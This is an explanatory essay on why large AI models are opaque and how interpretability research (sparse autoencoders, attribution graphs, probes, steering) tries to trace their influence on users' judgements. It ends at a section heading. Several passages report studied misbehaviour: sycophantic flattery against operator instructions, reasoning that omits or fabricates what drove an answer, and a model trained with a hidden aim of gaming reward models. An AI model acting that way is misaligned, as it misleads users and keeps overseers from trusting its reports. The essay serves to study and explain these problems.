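# Opacity in complex AI systems and the difficulty of tracing how they change human perception and values

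## What is opaque, and what there is to trace

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque to a person who can see its output but cannot follow the reasons for it. Large AI models are opaque to nearly everyone who uses them and, in important respects, to the companies that build them. People still consult them about their health, work and families. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice.

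If such conversations change what people notice, approve of or care about, we mostly don't know how. It is disputed whether opacity is the reason, that is, whether being unable to explain why a model gave an answer also leaves us unable to explain how the answer affected the person who read it.

### Models, parameters and activations

Programmers write ordinary software as a list of instructions. To make a trained model, developers instead set up a network of simple calculating units, feed it examples, and let an algorithm adjust the numbers inside the network whenever the output misses the target. Those numbers are the model's parameters. Most of them are "weights", the strengths of the connections between units. The units are called "neurons" because they loosely resemble brain cells.

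An activation is the value that one unit takes while the network processes a particular input. After training, the parameters stay fixed while the activations change with each input, so an explanation of a single answer has to cover both.

The units are arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose early layers might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces. These stages result from training and were not chosen by a programmer.

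Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it, in part by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The public uses a larger system that contains the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

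A recommender system ranks existing items, such as videos, posts, products and job adverts, by predicting from past behaviour which of them a given person will open, watch or buy. It can affect people's judgement through what it shows them, while a language model, which writes the text itself, can also do so through its wording.

### Opaque to whom

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'*, which later writers on opacity often cite, distinguishes three things that can keep a person from understanding why a system produces its outputs. The first is secrecy, when a company or state deliberately hides how the system works. The second is lack of technical skill, when the code is available but the person cannot read it. The third is the scale and character of machine learning itself, which can make a system too hard to follow even for a skilled reader with full access.

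*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts that Burrell drew these distinctions because different forms of opacity need different remedies. A disclosure law can deal with secrecy, and an independent expert can make up for a user's lack of skill. Neither does much about the opacity of machine learning itself. If a developer published every parameter of a large model, readers would have billions of unlabelled numbers from a network that stores more features of its input than it has dimensions to keep them apart, which researchers call superposition. The paper extends Burrell's list to six forms of opacity for use in government oversight. It argues that changing the available information or the institutions changes what overseers can see for four of the six, but not for the other two.

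*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that Burrell never quite defines opacity, and treats her machine-learning form of it as a variant of an older idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Humphreys defined opacity for scientific simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), but his definition also applies to machine learning. A process is opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know at t every epistemically relevant element of the process, which means roughly every step that bears on whether to accept the result. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X could never know them all, given the kind of being X is. Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because they run too fast and are too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

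On this definition, a model is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. It may be less opaque to an engineer than to a user, and it may become less opaque to the same engineer over a few months. Opacity can also increase over time. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that developers retrain some systems within weeks or months, so a new version may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it. The paper also distinguishes opacity in practice, where there are too much data and too many connections to go through, from opacity in principle, which it attributes to the system forming its own model of the patterns in its data. It finds both in virtually every system that developers train on large datasets.

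*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) objects that Humphreys leaves "relevant element" too vague. For example, a climate simulation might give a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres. Under a coarse description, the run is a single computation, and the scientist knows its result. It can also be described as a vast number of small additions, which nobody could go through, but then it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. The simulation might therefore not count as opaque on either description. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems to fit chatbots better, because someone puzzled by a chatbot's advice wants to know why it gave that advice rather than the opposite, and a list of multiplications would not help her.

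Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from any limitation in the person. Humphreys's later work on neural networks, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses, also turns towards the network. He used the term "representational opacity" to mean that we know little about how a network builds its model of the data, and that the resulting representation is hard to read, whereas the parts of an ordinary scientific model often each stand for something definite. Even if both are right, it is still useful to define opacity relative to a person, because anyone who complains of it must then say who is trying to trace the influence. A user, a developer, an outside researcher and a regulator have access to very different things.

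### Four things an AI system might change

"It changed my mind" can describe a change in any of several things. A perceptual judgement is a person's report of what is there, such as "my manager looks irritated on this video call". An attitude is an evaluation of a particular issue or object, such as the opinion that the town's new parking charge is a bad idea. A moral judgement is a verdict on how right or wrong an act is, such as "the neighbour was wrong to read his daughter's diary". A value priority is the weight someone gives to one general aim relative to others, such as caring more about living near family than about earning more money.

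Changes in perception, attitudes and values differ in how far they reach. A woman who comes to support a parking charge may change nothing else in her life. If she comes to rank income above family, she will probably decide differently about jobs, holidays and where to live, perhaps without ever thinking that she has changed her mind. So an experiment on whether faces look sad is little evidence about people's values, and a shift in one political attitude is not in itself a shift in values. People can also revise a judgement without changing how they act.

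### From a model to a society

To trace an AI system's influence is to follow a causal chain with four links:

1. The output link: what in the model produced this output?
2. The judgement link: how did the output change one person's judgement?
3. The persistence link: did the change last, and did it spread to other matters?
4. The society link: do many such changes add up?

Suppose a hospital in Bristol offers a nurse in Leeds a better-paid job, but her parents live ten minutes from her flat. She describes this to an AI assistant, asks whether she should take the job, and gets an answer warmly in favour.

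Perhaps the answer favoured Bristol because she told the story in a way that already leaned towards it. Models tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the user can contribute. Participants had to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers put the decision to a chatbot directly 20 times, it allotted the whole sum to the charity every time. In live conversations with participants, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.7, close to the £35.9 that human advisors suggested. Searching the model for a settled view on charity would therefore cover only part of the cause.

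The operator's written instructions are also an unreliable guide to how a system behaves. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, coded all 17,930 turns of conversation between young adults and a career-reflection agent that ran on GPT-4o. The agent's instructions were to avoid flattery and to challenge users gently. Half of its turns contained praise and almost none contained a challenge, though it followed easily checked rules, such as a limit on reply length.

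Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by introducing the cause themselves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers used a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. They set it to one of five strengths to make the model seek a relationship with the user more or less intensely. They therefore know what made the outputs differ between groups, though not why an unaltered model answers as it does.

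If the nurse accepts the job, she might have accepted it anyway. Tracing the judgement link requires knowing what she would have thought without the assistant, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually assign people to groups at random and compare the groups instead. Luettgau and colleagues did this with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. In the control group, whose members had discussed hobbies and interests, 59.5% also reported following advice. The difference of about 16 percentage points is a better measure of what the advice conversations added, though it still relies on people's own accounts of what they did. Of the three advice topics, careers, which the nurse discussed, had the lowest reported rate of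 following advice, at 64.8%.

Measuring trust in the advisor cannot replace this comparison. Participants in the lottery experiment rated the chatbot far more trustworthy than the human advisors, by nearly one standard deviation. But they gave the charity an average of £25.8 after talking to the chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a human and £30.4 after talking to no one, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The data are only 2.4 times as likely if the chatbot had no effect as if it had some effect, which is weak evidence and does not rule out a modest drop in generosity.

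A month later, the conversation may have had no lasting effect on the nurse, or she may have begun to put pay before family in other decisions too. Some effects fade. In the UK trial, personal advice briefly lowered well-being, but there was no difference from the control group at the follow-up. Results were less clear in the career-reflection trial, which compared the agent with nearly identical questions in a written survey. In the larger of its two studies, people who had talked to the agent finished slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. At the one-month follow-up, they reported exploring a wider range of careers. Nepal and colleagues found no link between the agent's flattery and any outcome, but the participants it had pressed most often for a decision ended with the most doubt. But the agent also asked again whenever people hesitated, so part of that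 association may reflect hesitation that people already had.

An effect that spreads to other subjects is harder to detect than one that persists, because researchers have to think to measure something the conversations were not about. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) measured something of this kind in 1,400 American adults, some of whom had 12 advice conversations with an AI system over three weeks. The effect in its title concerns people's interactions with other people, which is well outside the problems they had asked the AI about.

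Luettgau and colleagues estimate that up to a tenth of the world's population regularly uses language models. If a fifth of those users seek personal advice, which is also an upper estimate, that is about one person in fifty. Nepal and colleagues argue that even small effects per person add up at this scale. The effects may also cancel out. An assistant that supports whatever each user is already inclined to do would encourage one nurse to move to Bristol and another to stay where she is. The average would not change, even if both women became more certain. Randomised trials can also miss effects that spread between people. If enough nurses on a ward leave for better pay after consulting a chatbot, their colleagues may come to see leaving as normal without having used one themselves, so a control group from the same ward would have changed too.

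There are four views of the obstacle, and each roughly matches a different link in this chain. Some people place the difficulty at the output link and think researchers must look inside the model, because without knowing what produced an answer, nobody can tell what the model will do to other people on other topics. Others think researchers can measure influence from outside, and place the difficulty at the judgement link, where they see a shortage of good experiments. A third group places it at the persistence link, because companies withhold their records of what people ask and read over months of ordinary use. The fourth view is that values change together with the technology, which philosophers discuss as technomoral change. People who hold this view place the difficulty at the society link, because the standards for judging a change may have shifted too.

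## Why large models resist explanation

Suppose an AI assistant advises a nurse to move to Bristol for a job. An engineer with full access to the assistant could save every parameter and activation behind that advice. This would give her a complete record of the computation, but she still wouldn't know why the assistant recommended the job.

### Learned computation and mixed neurons

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) repeat the researcher Chris Olah's comparison between explaining a neural network and reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Compiling a program strips out the names and comments that would help a human reader, but somebody wrote the program with a plan, so there are steps to recover. Training a language model, by contrast, keeps whatever improves its predictions, whether or not the result divides into parts that a person would recognise. Mechanistic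 interpretability, the field that tries to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand, can succeed only if such parts exist.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its answer one token at a time. Its attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons, process the information at each position.

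Neurons are the obvious parts of a model to examine first. In image models, researchers have found neurons with a clear job, such as detecting curves. Neurons in language models are harder to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 randomly chosen neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If one neuron responds to salaries, French verbs and closing brackets, the engineer learns very little from knowing that it was active while the assistant answered the nurse.

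### Superposition in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A feature is a property of the input or task that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If the network has more features to represent than dimensions, the directions have to overlap.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose a tiny network must record whether a message concerns money, family or travel. The activations of two neurons describe a point on a plane, and a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. The network can still fit three topics in, by giving each one an arrow of length 1 and setting the arrows 120 degrees apart:

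- money: (1, 0)
- family: (−0.5, 0.87)
- travel: (−0.5, −0.87)

The numbers in brackets are the activations of the two neurons. The first neuron changes with all three topics and the second with two of them, so neither neuron means anything by itself.

The network checks for a topic by taking the dot product of the current activation and that topic's arrow, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. An arrow's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, with either of the others. When several topics are present, the activation is the sum of their arrows.

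| Topics present | Money reads | Family reads | Travel reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Money and family | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one topic present, the only errors are negative readings, which the network can remove by setting every negative number to zero. With two, it still picks out the right topics, but at half strength. With three, the arrows cancel, so the network can't distinguish a message about all three topics from a message about none of them.

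The arrangement therefore causes little interference as long as few features are active together. Language mostly meets that condition, since any given sentence involves only a few subjects. Larger networks also have more dimensions, and a space with many dimensions has a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so each pair interferes much less than the arrows do here.

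Researchers have directly shown superposition in small artificial networks, but for large models it remains a popular hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues call it useful but not yet well tested, and think it plausible that some features are more complicated shapes than single directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers can try to pull them apart by looking for a much larger set of directions, only a few of which they need for any one activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns such a set from the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of feature strengths:

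$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers for feature $i$, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

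Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of each active feature. It includes the length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. The number $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

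Suppose an autoencoder has found the three arrows above and its constants are zero. For a message about money alone, it gives the strengths 1, 0 and 0 and rebuilds the activation exactly, so its loss is $\lambda$. For a message about money and family, it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The reconstruction points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be, which adds a squared error of 0.25 to the penalty.

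The penalty also distorts the result when only money is present. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + 0.2f$, which is smallest when $f$ is 0.9, not 1. An autoencoder trained this way underestimates the strength of features. Templeton and colleagues believe this shrinkage significantly harms their results.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three autoencoders trained on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features had a clear subject. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another responded to mistakes in computer code, including division by zero and misspelt variable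 names, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

To find out whether a feature affects the output, the researchers clamped it, or held it at a chosen value while the model ran. One feature responded to sycophantic praise. In one test, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The unaltered model replied that the saying was old and well known. With the praise feature clamped at five times its maximum, the model called the user an unmatched genius.

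So the model contains a feature that corresponds to flattery and can produce it, which is encouraging for anyone who suspects flattery in the reply to the nurse. But five times the maximum is well outside normal use, and the experiment doesn't show how much the feature contributes to ordinary advice. The autoencoders' training text also contained no conversations in the chat format that people use with the model.

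These learned sets of directions, which researchers call dictionaries, are missing many features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be absent. Templeton and colleagues estimate that they would need about a billion working features to find one for something that occurs once in a billion tokens. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, and the other 22 million or so never became active in a test on ten million tokens. They think they may be orders of magnitude short of a full set even for the one layer they studied. Covering every layer by the same method would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

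More computing power would not settle what counts as a good dictionary of features. Researchers train dictionaries for accuracy and sparsity because they can measure both, and they hope that the features that score well are also the ones the model uses. Templeton and colleagues say they have no ground truth to check this against.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features is still not an explanation, because it leaves out how they produced the answer. An attribution graph is an attempt to draw that process. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

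1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate what the MLP layers do using features that are rarely active.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. This gives a replacement model whose working parts are features instead of neurons.
3. For one particular prompt, they add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed.
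4. They calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the next token. For a single connection, this is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the weight between the two.
5. They prune the features and connections that matter little, and group the rest under labels.

The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. With the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones. After step 3 the match is exact, but the corrections are specific to that prompt, so researchers need a new set for every new prompt (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

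In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. Dallas also connected directly to Austin, so the model seems to have reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The graph alone describes only the replacement model, but this result is good evidence that the original also uses the middle step.

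Error nodes are the part of the graph that nobody can read. *Circuit Tracing* gives them no incoming connections, so a path that reaches one stops there. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measured how much this limits tracing for four transcoder designs on the same 100 prompts. In the best design, 90% of the influence arriving at a typical node came from readable sources, but only 62% of the influence that ran from the prompt to the answer avoided error nodes. Small gaps compound along a path, so if each of five steps is 90% readable, the whole path is only about 59% readable.

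Attention was the other large gap. A graph with fixed attention patterns shows what information moved between words, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem when their 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, although the acronym needs its N. They suspect that the word mainly affected where the model directed its attention. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues added a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2026, describes a method that looks for the signals that make the model attend to one word from another, without using a replacement model. The gap now looks less permanent than it did in early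 2025.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as the successes and say that even those capture only a small part of the mechanism. Those examples were also short, while a reply to the nurse might run to 300 tokens. Each attribution graph explains one token, and even after pruning it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. To explain the whole reply, the engineer would have to read several hundred such graphs and then work out which tokens made the advice sound so warm.

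### Several explanations for one network

Even a graph without gaps might not be the only one that fits. With the three arrows, for example, adding those for money and family gives exactly the arrow for travel, pointing backwards. So "this message is about money and family" and "this message is emphatically not about travel" describe the same activation. An analyst could also replace all three arrows with two at right angles, which would rebuild every possible activation exactly. Because all these descriptions fit the activation, the analyst has to choose between them by preferring sparsity or by testing what the rest of the network does with the activation.

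In real models, the number of features found for a concept can depend on the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, which split into two in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest. It's hard to say which number is correct. Whether "the San Francisco feature" caused an answer therefore depends on how large a dictionary the researchers trained.

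Researchers also disagree about whether they need special features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built attribution graphs from the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones, and compared them with transcoder graphs on 30 prompts. At the levels of sparsity that people use in practice, one family of transcoders avoided error nodes better than the neurons did, but another did not. The paper argues that many transcoder features are effectively single neurons. In the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, 82% of a sample of features had no neuron whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3. Both findings may be right, because the two projects studied different models and different parts of them.

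Ameisen and colleagues point out that a replacement model can match the original model's output exactly on a prompt and still reach it by a different mechanism, so they test their graphs by intervening in the original model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, reports a similar problem in deep learning theory generally, where several incompatible idealised accounts may fit the same observed phenomenon.

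For the nurse's assistant, one team might trace the warm reply to features for flattery, and another to features for the enthusiasm in her message. Both graphs could reproduce the reply word for word. To choose between them, researchers would have to suppress each set of features in turn and see whether the advice changed. If suppressing either set changed it, both accounts might be partly right, because Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms running in parallel on almost every prompt they studied.

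### Stated reasoning

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing its internal computation, but its explanation may not be accurate. Many systems now write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. This text often reads like a sensible person working through a problem, but it is itself an output, and the model can produce a convincing argument without having used it to reach its answer.

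In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added a hint about the answer to a question, picked out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. The reasoning usually left the hint out. The researchers knew about its influence because they had planted it, but someone reading the reasoning would have missed it.

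Lindsey and colleagues found one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had a target answer before it began a calculation. Its written steps appeared to lead to that answer, but an attribution graph of its internal computation showed that the model had worked backward from the target and made up an intermediate value that would produce it. The example shows that this can happen, but a single case doesn't show how often it does.

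Models can also be wrong about their own abilities. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and the model agreed, although its design makes this impossible. When the researchers clamped a feature for internal conflict, or another for openness and honesty, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it.

Reviewers of the field are cautious for similar reasons. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, say it is still unclear whether models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning they give users. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, cites evidence that models' explanations can be superficial or misleading, and concludes that researchers need to check them against the mechanism. Those checks face all the difficulties of reading the mechanism. Stated reasoning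 can still be a useful clue. If the nurse's assistant wrote "she clearly wants to go, so I should be supportive", the engineer would have good reason to be suspicious. But if it wrote only about salaries and train times, the engineer could not rule out that the nurse's enthusiasm had influenced its answer.

### Automated and partial explanations

Some of these problems come from the amount of work involved. Nobody can read millions of features by hand, so researchers have begun to give the work to other models. For the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus describe what a feature responds to and then predict its activity on new text. For each of four features, they also had Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well a description fitted about 1,000 passages that had activated the feature. The fit was very good where a feature was strongly active and got worse as the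 activity weakened.

One opaque model can help explain another without circularity, because people can check Claude 3 Opus's predictions without understanding how it works. They only need to see whether the feature became active on the new text. It is harder to tell whether a feature responds to *every* passage that fits its description, and Templeton and colleagues could not measure this reliably.

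*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) extends automated interpretation from single features to whole attribution graphs. It groups related features into labelled clusters and compares interventions on these clusters with interventions on random sets of features of the same size from the same layers. A related post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports evidence from only one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and only on short factual prompts, which are very different from requests for personal advice. It does not yet deal with attention.

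Another reply to the pessimists is that people rarely need a complete explanation. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model whose training had given it a hidden aim of scoring well with reward models by catering to their known quirks. Reward models are automatic scorers that stand in for human raters during training. When a user asked for the top law schools, the model listed them and then changed the subject. Of 50 sampled continuations, 42% told the user to call the emergency services after witnessing a crime, and 56% encouraged voting. When the researchers suppressed features they had linked to the scorers' quirks, these shares fell to 6% and 0%. They could do this without knowing how the model recalls the names of law schools. Probes require even less knowledge of the mechanism. They are simple classifiers that read one chosen property from the activations, such as how the model represents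 its user.

This result is directly relevant to influence, since encouraging someone to vote is an attempt to change what they do. The features were also active in every conversation with the assistant, whatever the subject. But the researchers already knew about the hidden aim. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite probably miss the important computation in a model they had no reason to suspect. Partial explanations are therefore much more useful for confirming a suspected cause than for ruling one out.

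Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, raise a different worry, that a simplified stand-in for a model may contain the explainer's concepts and not the model's. The neuron graphs in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* show how this might happen. To study distress in the model Gemma 3 27B, the researchers had Claude Haiku keep only the candidate neurons that corresponded to apology and distress. This guaranteed that the resulting graph would appear to be about apology and distress. The graph may still be accurate, but only an intervention could show that the model relies on those neurons.

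### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read from the outset, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would have to reproduce the whole model, so any shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere. Error nodes illustrate her point. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, arguing that a simple model often predicts about as well as a complicated one when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful facts.

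Pafla and colleagues invent an example that shows the appeal of a simple points system. A clinic must decide whether to fast-track patients with chest pain to a heart specialist. It gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) and half a point for being over 65, and subtracts 1 point if the pain has a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with at least 2 points are fast-tracked. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points and waits. When the troponin result comes back high, the score rises to 2.5 and the patient is fast-tracked. Any member of staff can see what changed the decision and what would reverse it.

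The clinic then tries a chatbot. A doctor asks what would happen if the troponin result alone were normal, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Its reasons are plausible but imply nothing the doctor could check. The staff can't predict the chatbot's behaviour as they can the score's.

The score works because the clinic had already reduced the patient to four facts and the answer was yes or no. The nurse's message is not a set of separate facts. Its meaning depends on the order of her words, what she said earlier, and perhaps what she left out. A readable model could sort her message under "career" by counting words, but it could not write her a reply.

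Early language models were simple. As Atakishiyev and colleagues recount, they predicted each word from the few words before it, using probabilities that anyone could look up. They predicted poorly when the answer depended on a long stretch of text, and the number of probabilities grew exponentially with the number of words considered. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows ten thousand trillion sequences of four words. Nobody could read a table that long, even though each entry is easy to understand. Rudin's argument is therefore more useful for deciding when not to use a language model than for finding out what one has already done.

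## The view that the model must be opened

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for looking inside models in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He attributes many of the risks of AI to opacity. Developers who don't understand a model's internal mechanisms can't predict what it will do in new situations, so they struggle to rule out bad behaviour. Testing a model from the outside is least reliable for detecting deceit. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where you might learn something from how they answer but wouldn't rely on it.

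The essay is about deception, power-seeking and misuse, but its argument also applies to users' values. Suppose the nurse's assistant writes, "Bristol sounds like a great move for you." One model might produce this sentence because its computation weighed her pay and prospects against the distance from her parents. Another might produce it because her message sounded keen. Loosely speaking, the first aims to inform her and the second aims to please her, but she can't tell from the sentence which one wrote it. The difference would matter if she wrote again in a gloomier mood, because only the model that followed her tone would change its advice.

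An experimenter could tell these models apart from outside by sending the same facts in a keen tone and then in a reluctant one, but only if she suspected that tone mattered, and nobody can test every suspicion. If a harmful tendency appears in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a case, while a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about a thousand cases daily. Testers are even less likely to find the tendency if it appears only with certain users, such as recently bereaved people, because they may never write as one of them.

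Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" for models, a check-up that would probably find a wide range of problems. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The essay describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and others looked for it. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This suggests the tools are useful, but does not show that the teams needed them. Amodei also has a commercial interest, and says openly that Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it an advantage over competitors.

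### Reading a model's guesses about its user

A tendency that appears only with certain users requires the model to pick up something about who they are. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such guesses in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that is small and old by today's standards. They used linear probes, which estimate a property from a weighted sum of activations. For education, they worked as follows:

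1. They had language models write 4,500 conversations between a chatbot and imaginary users with an assigned level of schooling.
2. They added an unfinished chatbot sentence about the user's education to the end of each conversation, and recorded the 5,120 activations at its last token.
3. They gave each activation a weight, and adjusted the weights until the sum was high for one level of schooling and low for the others.
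4. They tested the result on a fifth of the conversations, which they had kept out of the training.

The probe's estimate is

$$p = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations, $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is the list of weights, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and 1, and the probe for "went to college" had the weights 1.5 and −1. The weighted sum would be 3 − 1 = 2, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of 0.88.

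Naseem warns that a probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the information. The unfinished sentence adds to this problem, since it may prompt the model to work out something it would otherwise have ignored. Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of probes, called "control" probes, on activations at the end of the user's own message, because earlier work had found that the direction that reads a property best may not be the best one for changing a model's behaviour. These probes were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%.

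### Steering the guess

To find out whether the guesses affect replies, the researchers changed them by steering the model with a direction $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + N\mathbf{v}$$

The number $N$ sets the strength, and a negative $N$ reverses the direction. In the example above, subtracting the probe's weights once changes the activations from (2, 1) to (0.5, 2). The weighted sum falls to −1.25 and the probability to 0.22, so the rest of the network receives activations like those for someone who did not go to college.

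Chen and colleagues did this in ten layers for every token of the reply. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two replies to each question with opposite settings, then asked GPT-4 to match each reply to its setting, which it would get right about half the time by guessing.

| Attribute | Accuracy of reading probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
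|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 97% |

When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user who received that answer would have a false belief and no reason to suspect that her apparent income had influenced it. But because the researchers chose how strongly to intervene, the experiment doesn't show that poorer users actually received this answer.

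They then built a dashboard called TalkTuner, which displays the four guesses beside the chat and lets the user change them. Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used it to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time, well below the accuracy on the invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

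Nearly half of the participants found biased responses. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, set his status to low, and got eight days. Three found that the answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male. The man who had asked about the Maldives also kept getting suggestions for dresses, although he had not mentioned his gender, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The probe's reading was wrong about his gender but accurately showed the model's classification, and a researcher who knew only his real gender would have struggled to explain the suggestions.

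### Persuasion and character traits

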